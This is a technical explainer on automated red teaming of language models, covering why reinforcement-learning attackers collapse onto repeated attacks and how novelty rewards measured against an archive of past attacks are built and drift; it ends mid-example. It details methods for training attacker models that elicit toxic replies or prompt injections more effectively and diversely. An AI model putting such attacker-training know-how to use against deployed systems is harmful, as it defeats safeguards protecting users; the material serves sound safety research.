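# Novelty rewards measured against a growing archive of past successful attacks

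## Why attackers trained by reinforcement learning repeat themselves

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults before they harm anyone. In a language model, the fault is usually a bad reply, such as an insult, a leaked telephone number, or instructions that the developer meant the model to withhold. Human testers can write prompts to look for these faults, but their time is expensive and they can try only a limited number. Automated red teaming uses a second language model to write the prompts.

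A developer who wants to repair a model needs to know the different ways it fails, and a thousand rewordings of one successful prompt add little to the original. Reinforcement learning methods make a model more likely to do whatever earned it a reward, so an attacker trained with them tends to produce such rewordings. One remedy is to also reward the attacker for novelty, measured by comparing each new attack with a stored collection of old ones.

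### The red-teaming loop

Training involves three models. The attacker writes a prompt, and the target, the model under test, answers it. The judge, a classifier or another language model, scores the answer by how far the attack succeeded. A training algorithm then adjusts the attacker's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, so that high-scoring prompts become more likely. The cycle repeats with a new batch of prompts.

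The reinforcement-learning version goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a paper from DeepMind and New York University. The target was a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier judged whether its replies were offensive. Before any training, 3.7% of the attacker's half a million questions drew an offensive reply. Reinforcement learning raised the rate above 40%, but 78% of the questions at that setting contained the same word, because the attacker had found one pattern that worked and kept to it.

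### How the scores change the attacker

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each according to the probabilities it assigns to every token in its vocabulary. Researchers call this rule the policy. Ordinary training uses calculus to work out how to adjust a model, but that doesn't work here because discrete words and another model's reply lie between the attacker and the judge's verdict. Policy-gradient methods instead sample texts from the attacker and make each one more probable in proportion to its score.

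Raw scores give a noisy signal. If every attack in a batch scores between 0.8 and 0.9, the algorithm makes all of them more likely, including the weaker ones. Most methods therefore subtract a baseline, the expected score, and train on the remainder, called the advantage. In actor-critic methods, a second learned function estimates that baseline, as the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* explains (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method, also restrains the size of each step. Suppose a token in a successful attack had probability 0.10 when the attacker wrote the batch. With the common limit of 20%, PPO stops rewarding any rise beyond 0.12 until the attacker has written a new batch.

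Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the brake and drops the critic. The attacker writes several attacks for the same request, and each attack's advantage is its distance from the group's average score:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of attack $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the group mean and $\sigma_r$ is the group's standard deviation. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) used groups of 16 attacks, with a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If one of the 16 attacks succeeds, its advantage is about 3.9 and each failure gets about −0.26. If 15 succeed, each success gets only about 0.26. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the group does not change the attacker.

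An attacker that chases the score alone can drift into gibberish. Trainers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, write the basic objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[R(y) - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|z)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|z)\big)\right]$$

where $z$ is the instruction to the attacker, $y$ the target's reply, $R(y)$ the judge's score, $\pi$ the attacker's policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the policy of a pre-trained reference model, usually the attacker before training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{KL}$ is the average, over texts the attacker writes, of the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows when the attacker favours texts that the reference model would seldom write. The weight $\beta$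 sets the price of moving away.

Korbak and Perez (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximising reward without the KL penalty unavoidably collapses the model's distribution. With the penalty, the best possible policy is a copy of the reference model reweighted by multiplying each attack's original probability by $e^{R/\beta}$. Two attacks with the same average reward keep their original ratio, so in theory neither crowds out the other.

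That protection is weak. If the reference model wrote one attack a hundred times as often as another, the ideal policy does too. A small $\beta$ also turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. Tava used 0.005, and at that value, if one attack succeeds one percentage point more often than another, the formula multiplies its relative probability by about seven. When Hong and colleagues raised $\beta$, the attacks became more varied but fewer of them worked, and no value they tried gave both variety and success.

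### Two equally good attacks

An attacker can come to repeat one attack even when another works equally well. Suppose attacks A and B always succeed and everything else the attacker writes fails. At the start, the attacker writes A 11% of the time and B 9% of the time, so a group of 20 attacks contains on average 2.2 copies of A and 1.8 of B. The mean score is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each success has an advantage of 2.

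GRPO gives every copy of A and B the same advantage, so A gets a larger total update because it has more copies. Suppose each copy adds 0.05 times its advantage to the attack's logit, the number from which the model computes the attack's probability. A's logit then rises by 0.22 and B's by 0.18, so A's lead is larger in the next group. The table shows the expected values over 15 rounds. It leaves out clipping and the KL penalty, and it assumes that there are so many failing attacks, each so rare, that their logits barely change.

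| Round | Share of A | Share of B | Share of failing attacks | A written per B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 9% | 80% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 28% | 16% | 56% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 63% | 14% | 23% | 4.5 |
| 15 | 88% | 5% | 7% | 17 |

The success rate climbs from 20% to 93%, which looks like excellent progress. B's share of the attacks grows at first as the failing attacks lose theirs, then shrinks, even though B has never failed.

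The example applies a result by Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*. For two correct answers $a$ and $b$, they show that the expected change in the log-ratio of their probabilities after one update is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)}\right] = \eta\, A^{+} K \,\big(\pi(a) - \pi(b)\big)$$

with $\eta$ the step size, $A^{+}$ the advantage of a correct answer and $K$ the group size. The change is proportional to the lead that $a$ already has. An exact tie does not last either, since a finite group will sooner or later contain more copies of one answer than of the other. Lochab and colleagues compare the process to a Pólya urn, in which one draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour, so that early luck hardens into a lasting majority.

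An answer is unlikely to recover once its probability falls well below $1/K$. At 0.5%, B would appear in about one in ten groups of 20. In the other nine, it receives no reward and its probability falls slightly further relative to A's. The objective does not correct this, because a policy that writes only A has the same expected score as one that divides its output evenly between A and B.

Lochab and colleagues studied mathematics problems and left the KL penalty out of their experiments. The argument also applies to red teaming because it requires only a pass-or-fail judge and more than one passing answer. Real attacks do differ in quality, though, so the narrowing both reinforces itself and favors the attacks that work better. Tava measured how far apart attacks on the same request lay. From the first round onwards, the average distance between successful attacks was 70% to 93% of the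 average for the whole pool. New attacks that most resembled an earlier success also succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than the others. After more than 20 rounds against a target that was also learning, at least 83% of the attacks opened with the same four words. Tava attributes the narrowing to the success-only reward but cautions that each condition had a single run.

Other groups have found the same pattern. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, report that reinforcement learning overfits to the reward and produces nearly identical successful attacks. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, found that attacks became less varied in three runs while success kept rising.

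### Why more randomness does not help

An obvious way to reduce repetition is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes the attacker's output less predictable. The model divides its logits by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a token that is 100 times as likely as another at a temperature of 1 is only ten times as likely at a temperature of 2. The ranking of the tokens stays the same. Hong and colleagues got more varied attacks by raising the temperature from 0.7 to 2.0 during training, but a novelty reward produced far more variety.

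An entropy bonus changes the training objective instead. It rewards the attacker for high entropy, $-\sum p \log p$, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. Lochab and colleagues prove that with a small enough bonus on whole answers, there is a single best policy, which divides its probability equally among all the correct answers. In training, however, they found the gains small and inconsistent, partly because the bonus also rewards spreading probability over answers that fail.

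An entropy bonus also rewards variety in wording, even when the attacks all use the same strategy. An attacker that knows one strategy and phrases it in a thousand equally likely ways has an entropy of about 6.9 (in natural-logarithm units). An attacker with ten equally likely strategies and one phrasing for each has an entropy of about 2.3. The first attacker therefore earns a larger bonus, although a developer looking for different faults would prefer the second.

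In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft trained otherwise identical attackers against GPT-4.1, with and without an entropy bonus on the opening tokens, where an attack usually sets its strategy. The bonus raised the final entropy per token from 1.02 to 1.60, but the average distance between attacks on the same request rose only from 0.30 to 0.34, and the attack success rate fell from 83.9% to 73.4%. When the researchers read the attacks, they found that the surface framing varied more but the underlying strategies were much the same small set. A somewhat larger bonus made the text incoherent. They conclude that the reward causes the repetition, because it favours whatever framing works reliably and gives no incentive to try alternatives.

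Even a perfectly tuned entropy bonus does not depend on what the attacker has written before, and neither does temperature. An attacker that knows 50 successful attacks and writes each of them equally often has the same entropy this week as last week, so it receives the same bonus even though it has discovered nothing new. Hong and colleagues call such methods memory-independent, and found that they covered fewer kinds of attack than methods that keep a record of past attacks.

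### Giving the attacker a memory

The record is called the archive: a stored set of earlier attacks with which the system compares each new one. Hong and colleagues kept every attack from the training run, while other designs keep only the successes. Looking for exact duplicates would achieve little, since changing one word would defeat the check. Most systems therefore compare embeddings. An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers, that a separate model computes from a text in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree:

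$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For example, the similarity of (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24/25, or 0.96, and that of (3, 4) and (−4, 3) is 0. Real embeddings have many more dimensions, but the calculation is the same.

An attack's novelty is its distance from the archive, and the novelty reward is the part of the attacker's reward that rises with that distance. In the example of the 50 attacks, all of them may earn a novelty reward in the first week. By the second week, the archive contains an exact copy of each one (a similarity of 1), so repeating them earns less and the attacker has a reason to write a new attack.

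A drawback of rewarding novelty is that the reward becomes nonstationary, meaning the same action can get different scores at different times in training. When the reward counts only success and the target and judge are fixed, an attack has the same expected score throughout training. With a novelty reward, the score also depends on what the archive held when the attacker wrote the attack.

Three things can change during training, and their effects are easy to confuse: the attacker's policy, the archive, and the target. The attacker's policy changes in every run. This alters which attacks reach the judge and, under GRPO, how large an advantage a successful attack receives. An attack that gets an advantage of 3.9 as the only success in its group gets 0.26 when 14 others also succeed, even if the judge gives it the same score. Adding attacks to the archive or removing them changes an attack's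 novelty reward even if the attacker and the target stay the same. The target changes only if someone trains it too. Bullwinkel and colleagues did so in some of their runs, switching between training the attacker and training the target every ten steps, and an attack that worked before such a switch may fail after it. Tava compared a frozen target with one that kept learning, and the attacks became less varied against both.

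## How the novelty reward is built

The designer of a novelty reward has to decide which attacks to store, how to measure the distance between two attacks, how to combine thousands of distances into one number, and when to add new attacks to the archive. Much later work starts from the choices Hong and colleagues made in their 2024 method, curiosity-driven red teaming.

### Curiosity-driven red teaming

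The name comes from curiosity-driven exploration, a group of reinforcement learning techniques that reward a program for reaching situations it has not met before. Hong and colleagues took the objective with the KL penalty and added an entropy bonus and a novelty reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[R(y) - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|z)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|z)\big) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x|z) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)\Big]$$

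Here $x$ is the attack, and the other symbols are as before. $\lambda_E$ is the weight on the entropy bonus, and each $\lambda_i$ is the weight on a novelty term $B_i$. One novelty term compares the attack's words with those of earlier attacks, and the other compares embeddings. Both novelty terms had a weight of 1, while the entropy bonus had a weight of 0.01 and the KL penalty 0.001. Neither novelty term depends on the target's reply, so an attack that fails can still earn a novelty reward.

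The attacker was GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, a small model even at the time. In the first task, it received the first four words of a film review and added up to ten tokens, and another GPT-2 continued the text. In the second, it saw three ordinary instructions and wrote a fourth, which the target then tried to follow. The targets in this task were an instruction-following version of GPT-2 and Dolly-v2-7B, which has seven billion parameters. A hate-speech classifier judged the replies. The comparison included plain reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning with a reward for varied replies from the target, and an untrained attacker prompted for attacks with or without examples.

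On the film reviews, the curiosity-driven attacker drew about as many toxic replies as the other trained attackers, with much more varied attacks. On the instruction tasks it also succeeded more often. Hong and colleagues suggest that exploration helped there because successful attacks were harder to find. They then generated 120,000 attacks each against Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. Their method found about 50,000 different attacks with a toxicity score above 0.9, while the baselines typically found around 500. Results from plain reinforcement learning varied widely, and four runs against GPT-3.5 found 11, 39, 69 and 8,395. When they tested the reward terms separately, the word-overlap term increased variety in both wording and meaning, the entropy bonus alone did little, and all three terms together gave the most variety.

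Some of this advantage comes from how the researchers measured it. They scored variety with the same two kinds of similarity that they trained their attacker to reduce, which favours their method over the baselines. The count of different attacks avoids that problem, but it treats any change of wording as a new attack. The toxicity classifier was also imperfect, since its labels matched GPT-4's on only about three quarters of the replies. This matters most for the paper's best-known result, 196 successful attacks on LLaMA2-7b-chat, a model trained to avoid toxic replies. Many of the published examples are harmless questions about pets or families. The model answered them with muddled refusals, which the classifier scored as toxic.

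### What enters the archive

Curiosity-driven red teaming stores failed attacks as well as successful ones. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) extends the method and does the same, as does *RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that reimplements five red-teaming methods on the same training code. *RedTopic* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also adds every attack in each batch to its archive. Storing only successful attacks is therefore the exception in practice.

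If the archive stores only successful attacks, an attacker can be rewarded repeatedly for the same useless text. Suppose an attack gets 1 point if it succeeds, plus a novelty reward between 0 and 1. An exact copy of a stored success gets 1 point for succeeding and 0 for novelty. A failed text that resembles nothing in the archive gets 0 for success and 1 for novelty, and because it never enters the archive, it gets the same point each time it is repeated. Repeating it therefore scores as well as repeating a known success. Designers can prevent this by archiving every attempt, so that the text loses its novelty after its first use, or by giving the novelty reward only to attacks that succeed.

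Storing failures also has drawbacks. A small change can turn a failed attack into a successful one, but the archive lowers the reward for trying similar attacks. Targets usually sample their replies at random, so an attack that failed once might succeed the next time, but by then it no longer counts as novel. Failures can also fill most of the archive. At the 3.7% success rate that Perez and colleagues measured before training, more than 96% of the entries would be failures.

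The two kinds of archive also steer the attacker differently. Tava found that attacks resembling an earlier success kept their advantage even after the target had learned from the attacks. An archive of successes therefore steers the attacker away from the kinds of attack that are most likely to succeed. An archive of all attempts steers it away from those and from the kinds that have failed.

The archive can cover only part of the training run, such as a single conversation. In the multi-step training that Beutel and colleagues use, the attacker makes several attempts in a row, and Tava describes their reward as favouring attacks that differ from past attempts. If the archive contains only attempts from the current conversation, it starts empty each time. The attacker then has to vary its attacks within a conversation, but it could repeat the same five attacks in every conversation and still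 earn full reward. In experiments by Hong and colleagues, the baseline that rewarded varied replies ended up with less varied replies than their own method did. They suspect this was because the baseline had an even shorter memory, comparing replies only within the current batch.

### How distance is measured

The simplest measure counts shared words. BLEU, a score that researchers designed for machine translation, measures how many of a text's n-grams (sequences of $n$ words) also occur in a set of reference texts. When the references are the attacker's own earlier texts, the score is called SelfBLEU. For an archive $\mathcal{X}$, Zhao and colleagues write the word-overlap reward as

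$$B_{\text{word}}(x) = -\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=2}^{5} \text{BLEU}_n(x, \mathcal{X})$$

Suppose the archive contains "tell me a joke about a cat" and the new text is "tell me a story about a dog". Three of the new text's six word pairs occur in the old one, so the word-pair overlap is 0.5 (leaving out BLEU's correction for length). If the archive also contains "write a story about a dog", all six pairs have occurred before, although neither entry is a copy of the new text. "Recount a tale concerning a hound" shares no word pair with either entry, so it counts as entirely new despite meaning nearly the same as the second entry.

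Embeddings are meant to catch such rewordings. Hong and colleagues used cosine similarity between sentence embeddings for their second novelty term, and most later designs do the same. But a sentence embedding reflects an attack's style and format as well as its subject, so two requests for the same harmful thing can have low similarity if one is written as a poem and the other as a business letter.

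Ding and colleagues tried to separate an attack's topic from the rest of it. They feed the attack and the target's reply into LLaMA-Guard-3-1B, a small model that classifies unsafe conversations, and compare the resulting embeddings rather than topic labels. To check the measure, they collected attacks that shared a template but differed in topic, and attacks that shared a topic but differed in template. The table gives average distances, with ranges where they tested three sets.

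| Attacks compared | Word distance | Sentence distance | LLaMA-Guard distance | DuoGuard distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template, many topics | 0.01–0.04 | 0.21–0.27 | 0.11–0.15 | 0.11–0.15 |
| Many templates, one topic | 0.03–0.09 | 0.26–0.50 | 0.03–0.05 | 0.10–0.17 |
| Many templates, many topics | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

Sentence embeddings mostly placed attacks on a single topic farther apart than attacks that used one template across many topics. LLaMA-Guard's embeddings ranked the sets correctly, but those from DuoGuard, another safety classifier, did not distinguish them, so the measure depends heavily on which classifier supplies the embeddings.

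Older methods looked less diverse when diversity was measured by topic. Against GPT-4o, Ding and colleagues found that curiosity-driven red teaming succeeded 82% of the time, but the average topic distance between its successful attacks was only 0.01. Their own method reached 0.14, with a success rate of 24%. Adding the topic reward to DiveR-CT raised its topic distance from 0.02 to 0.05 and cut its success rate from 80% to 48%.

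Much of the variety in their attacks, however, came from the varied starting texts, and the topic reward was not the main source. Their attacker starts each attack from a harmless text, such as a Reddit post, and earns a second reward if the target's reply stays close to that text. Removing this second reward lowered topic distance from 0.14 to 0.03 and raised the success rate to 62%, even though the topic reward was still in place.

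A designer can also compare strategies. *PIPETTE* (2026) deals with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while doing a task. Its attacker earns a reward between 0 and 1 for using strategies that a stored dictionary does not yet cover. The researchers chose this design because, in the reinforcement learning methods they studied, attackers could satisfy ordinary diversity rewards by rewording a few strategies.

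### How distances become one number

A new attack has a distance from each entry in the archive, and a rule must reduce these distances to a single reward. Let $s_i$ be the cosine similarity between the new attack and entry $i$ of $N$ entries, and let $\mathcal{N}_k$ be the set of $k$ entries most similar to the new attack. The table shows the main rules with an example. In the example, the archive holds 90 copies of a common attack and 10 copies of a rare one, and the similarity between the two is 0. The last column is for a new kind of attack that has a similarity of 0.2 with every entry.

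| Rule | Formula | Copy of the common attack | Copy of the rare attack | New kind of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | $-\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$ | −90 | −10 | −20 |
| Mean | $1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$ | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Nearest neighbour | $1 - \max_i s_i$ | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| k nearest neighbours, $k = 16$ | $1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{N}_k} s_i$ | 0 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| Hard block at similarity 0.9 | 1 if $\max_i s_i < 0.9$, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

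Some papers leave out the 1 in these formulas, which lowers every reward by the same amount and doesn't change the ranking. The sum and the mean both give a higher reward for copying the rare attack than for finding a new one, because they measure how far an attack lies from the bulk of the archive. The nearest-neighbour rule gives no reward for copying either the rare attack or a common one. With 16 neighbours, a copy of the rare attack still counts as somewhat novel, because the archive has only ten copies of it and so the other six neighbours are unrelated. Word overlap behaves much like the nearest-neighbour rule because BLEU, as Zhao and colleagues point out, picks the best-matching reference for each n-gram.

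Hong and colleagues write their embedding term as a sum, but they probably used a mean. In an appendix, they explain that a weight of 1 may work best because the novelty terms have the same range as the judge's score, from 0 to 1. A sum over the 40,000 attacks in one experiment would far exceed that range. A difference of 0.01 in average similarity would change the reward by 400 points, while success would add at most 1 point. Their settings also limit rewards to a range of 10, so nearly every attack would reach the limit and earn the same reward. Zhao and colleagues, who reused the settings, describe the term as an average.

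Zheng and colleagues write the term as a sum over attacks sampled from the buffer. Sampling saves computation and works well enough for an average, since a random sample has roughly the same average as the whole archive. But it would make the nearest-neighbour rule unreliable, because the sample would usually miss the closest attack. If the archive has 40,000 entries and one is an exact copy of the new attack, a sample of 100 has a 0.25% chance of including it.

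It is less clear how much the choice of $k$ matters in training. Zhao and colleagues compared attackers that used 1 neighbour, 16 neighbours or the whole archive, all with success rates of 68% to 69%. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which rises with the effective number of different texts in a sample.

| Entries compared | Vendi score, wording | Vendi score, meaning | Average distance |
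|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.113 | 0.39 |
| 16 | 0.96 | 0.123 | 0.39 |
| Whole archive | 0.90 | 0.117 | 0.41 |

The whole-archive rule scored highest on average distance, which is what it rewards, and the 16-neighbour rule scored highest on both Vendi scores. But each figure averages only three runs, and the differences in the Vendi score for meaning are within the reported error. The evidence for the 16-neighbour rule is somewhat stronger in curiosity-driven red teaming itself, where adding the rule raised the Vendi score for meaning from 0.083 to 0.102, with a slightly higher success rate.

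Zheng and colleagues use an attack's nearest neighbours in the archive to estimate $\rho(x)$, the density of the archive around it, and reward $-\ln \rho(x)$, so the reward is higher where the archive is sparser. Their method beat both curiosity-driven red teaming and DiveR-CT on a combined score for toxicity and diversity. That score includes the same density estimate, so the comparison favours their method, which was trained on it.

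A hard block does away with degrees of novelty. *Diversity Seeking Techniques for Red-Teaming Large Language Models* (2025), a paper from Korea University, introduced a technique called Defender, which withholds the reward for any prompt that the attacker has already discovered. In the notation above, the attacker would earn

$$R(y)\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[\max_i s_i < \tau\big]$$

where the second factor is 1 if no entry has a similarity of $\tau$ or more, and 0 otherwise. The researchers report that Defender and a companion technique made existing reinforcement learning attackers both more effective and more varied. A block also avoids the loophole of the success-only archive, because a failed attack earns nothing whether or not it is stored. Its weakness is the threshold. If only exact copies count as already discovered, changing one word restores the whole reward. A lower threshold catches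 rewordings but may also block attacks that exploit a different fault in similar language.

### When the archive is updated

Attackers write attacks in batches, and the order of scoring and storing determines whether duplicates within a batch lower each other's novelty scores. Ding and colleagues score a batch of 64 attacks, train the attacker on the scores, and only then add the batch to their collection. If ten of the 64 are identical and the collection has nothing like them, all ten get the full novelty score.

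Under GRPO, scoring attacks only against the old archive can remove the pressure to vary. Suppose a group has 16 successful attacks, none of them in the archive yet, and 12 are identical while the other four are unlike anything else. All 16 might get a novelty reward of 1, in which case every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group. If the system also compares the attacks with one another under the nearest-neighbour rule, the 12 copies get 0 and the other four still get 1. The copies then have an advantage of −0.58 and the others 1.73, so training moves the attacker away from the repeated attack.

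Such a comparison has to leave out the attack itself. Otherwise each attack's nearest neighbour is its own entry, with a similarity of 1, and no attack counts as novel. Another option is to score and store the attacks one at a time, but then the first copy gets the full reward and the other 11 get nothing, although the texts are identical and their order in the batch is arbitrary.

The timing also means that novelty rewards logged at different points in training are not comparable. An attack from the first batch was scored against a nearly empty archive, and one from the last batch against a full one. Zheng and colleagues criticise earlier work for using these logged rewards to measure diversity, and instead recompute every attack's score against the final archive.

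Updates can also come less often than every batch. *PIPETTE* divides training into periods, each with its own version of the strategy dictionary. If the dictionary never changed, an attacker could earn the maximum reward by finding one successful strategy outside it and repeating that strategy for the rest of training. The attacker can still do this between updates, so longer periods give it more time to repeat itself, though they also give it a steadier reward to learn from.

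## How the reward changes as the archive grows

As the archive grows, the same text can earn a novelty reward of 0.9 in one batch and 0.2 a few batches later. Reward drift is the change in an attack's novelty reward caused by adding or removing archive entries. How quickly rewards drift, and for which attacks, depends mainly on the rule that combines an attack's distances from the archive entries into one number.

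### Level, scale and ranking

Drift can take three forms. The table shows each of them for three attacks with invented rewards.

| | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| After drift in level | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| After drift in scale | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| After drift in ranking | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Drift in level changes every reward by the same amount. GRPO cancels it by subtracting the group's average score before training. Drift in scale shrinks or stretches the differences between attacks. Attack A is still the most novel, but its lead over attack C has fallen from 0.4 to 0.2, so novelty counts for less relative to the judge's score. Drift in ranking changes which attack is the most novel. The archive is meant to have this effect when the attacker keeps repeating an attack.

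The three usually occur together, but they are worth separating because any one of them could make the novelty curve in a training log fall.

### The mean turns the archive into one vector

Without the constant 1, an attack's novelty under the mean rule is its average cosine similarity to the archive with the sign reversed. Scale every embedding to length 1, so that cosine similarity is simply the dot product. Let $u$ be the new attack's embedding and $v_1, \dots, v_N$ those of the archive. Then

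$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u \cdot v_i \;=\; -\,u \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\Big) \;=\; -\,u \cdot m$$

where $m$ is the archive's mean embedding. The archive may hold 40,000 attacks, but it affects the reward only through this one vector. Any two archives with the same mean give every attack the same reward, whatever they contain.

The dot product also equals $-\|m\|\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the new attack and the mean. Novelty therefore rises as this angle grows, and it is highest when the attack points exactly opposite the mean. If no real text lies in that direction, the highest reward goes to the text with the largest angle from the mean that the attacker can write.

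Rewarding average distance from the archive can penalise a new attack. Suppose half the archive is copies of one attack, with embedding (1, 0), and the other half is copies of another, with embedding (0, 1). A further copy of either attack has an average cosine distance of 0.5 from the archive. A text halfway between them, at about (0.71, 0.71), has an average distance of only 0.29, although nobody has tried it. Under the nearest-neighbour rule, which uses the distance to the closest archived attack, the copies get 0 and the new text gets 0.29.

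The length of $m$ sets the scale of the reward, since novelty always lies between $-\|m\|$ and $\|m\|$. The squared length equals the average similarity over all pairs of archive entries, including each entry paired with itself. If the attacks become more varied and the average similarity falls from 0.64 to 0.36, the length falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The same difference in $\cos\theta$ then changes the reward by a quarter less, so under this rule the reward for variety weakens as the archive becomes more varied.

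The ranking depends only on the direction of $m$, which new attacks change more and more slowly. Adding a batch of $b$ attacks with mean embedding $\bar v$ to an archive of $N$ moves the mean to

$$m' = m + \frac{b}{N+b}\,(\bar v - m)$$

Zhao and colleagues generated 256 attacks in each of 2,000 steps. In a run of that size, the second batch makes up half of the archive when it enters, while the last makes up only 1/2,000. Late in training, the attacker can therefore fill a whole batch with one attack without noticeably changing which attacks count as novel.

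With a sum instead of a mean, the novelty is $-N\,u\cdot m$. The sum and the mean rank attacks identically at any one moment, because $N$ is the same for all of them, but with the sum, the differences in novelty between attacks grow with the archive. In the film-review experiment by Hong and colleagues, the attacker generated 100,000 attacks. If the direction and length of the mean stayed the same, a true sum would make these differences 100 times as large at the end as at 1,000 entries. Hong and colleagues warn that designers must tune the novelty weight to stop novelty from dominating the objective, but under a true sum, no fixed weight could do that for a whole run.

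Limiting the archive's size keeps the sum from growing indefinitely and the mean from becoming slow to change. When Beutel and colleagues implemented curiosity-driven red teaming as a baseline, they compared each attack only with those from the last ten batches. Each new batch therefore makes up about a tenth of the comparison set, but an attack counts as novel again once the attacker has avoided it for ten batches.

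### The case against the mean

Zhao and colleagues argue mathematically for replacing the mean with nearest neighbours in their method, DiveR-CT. They consider an attacker that finds an unusual attack and then writes nearly the same one again.

Let $r_t$ be the mean novelty of an attack scored against an archive of $t$ entries. The attack then enters the archive, and the attacker writes a near-copy, whose cosine similarity to the original is $1-\epsilon$ for some small $\epsilon$. Zhao and colleagues assume that the near-copy is as similar to each older entry as the original was. Its reward is then an average of $t$ old terms and one new one:

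$$r_{t+1} = \frac{t\,r_t + (\epsilon - 1)}{t+1}
\qquad\text{so}\qquad
r_{t+1} - r_t = \frac{\epsilon - 1 - r_t}{t+1}$$

Since $r_t$ lies between −1 and 1, the change has limits on both sides:

$$\frac{\epsilon - 2}{t+1} \;\le\; r_{t+1} - r_t \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon}{t+1}$$

With 999 entries in the archive, the near-copy loses at most about 0.002. As $t$ grows, both limits approach zero, so a near-copy of a highly rewarded attack earns almost the same reward. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the reward stagnates and encourages the attacker to repeat outliers.

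For the reward based on the $k$ nearest neighbours, they again assume that the copies are nearly identical and as far from the older neighbours as the original is, and also that they lie much closer to the original than its furthest neighbour does. Each copy added to the archive then replaces the furthest remaining old neighbour in the set of $k$. After $k$ copies, the set contains only copies, and the reward is at most $-1$ plus the largest of the small distances to these copies, which is practically its minimum.

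This result does not depend on the size of the archive. Suppose an attack has a similarity of 0.2 to all its old neighbours and $k$ is 16, as in DiveR-CT. Each copy replaces a similarity of 0.2 with one close to 1, which lowers the reward by about 0.8/16, or 0.05. Training uses batches of 256, so an attack that makes up a sixteenth of a batch, or 16 copies, can lose all its novelty in one step.

### Does the argument hold?

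The limits are correct for exact copies, but they describe a single step, and small steps accumulate. If an attack has an average similarity of $\bar s$ to $n$ old entries and the attacker adds $m$ exact copies of it, its average distance from the archive becomes

$$\frac{n\,(1-\bar s)}{n+m}$$

The novelty of a repeated attack approaches zero as copies accumulate in the archive. It halves once there are as many copies as older entries. In a run of 512,000 attacks, if the attacker switched to a single attack at the halfway point, that attack's novelty would halve by the end. If it switched with a tenth of the run left, the novelty would fall by only 10%. A mean over the archive does respond to repetition, but the response takes longer in proportion to the archive's size.

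A more serious objection is that the argument compares an attack's reward with the reward of a near-copy one step later, whereas a policy gradient responds to differences between attacks that the system scores at about the same time. The attacker can learn a great deal even if the reward for a given attack stays constant throughout training, as the judge's score does when the target is fixed. Under the mean rule, the difference in novelty between two attacks $u_a$ and $u_b$ is $-(u_a - u_b)\cdot m$, which does not shrink just because the archive is large.

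The assumption about older entries also leaves out a potentially larger effect. If two attacks have a cosine similarity of 0.99, then $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and their embeddings are $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, or about 0.14, apart. Moving that far can change the mean novelty by up to 0.14 times the length of $m$. If that length is 0.8, the change can reach about 0.11, roughly 50 times the largest change that the derivation allows at 1,000 entries. A slight rewording can therefore still raise the reward noticeably if it moves the attack away from the mean.

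The signal therefore becomes rigid rather than fading, as the argument suggests it would. In a large archive, the mean keeps rewarding movement in almost the same direction, whatever the attacker has written recently. Zhao and colleagues' plots of the average embeddings of their runs fit this account. Curiosity-driven runs extended mainly in one direction, while DiveR-CT runs covered the space more evenly. However, the plots show only two dimensions, and DiveR-CT also treats the judge's score as a threshold to reach, so the choice of neighbours may not explain the whole difference.

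### One cluster and one outlier

A small example shows how much the size of the archive matters. The archive starts with 99 identical attacks, and the attacker then finds an outlier and writes it repeatedly. The outlier's embedding is at right angles to those of the 99 attacks, so its distance is 1 from each of them and 0 from its own copies.

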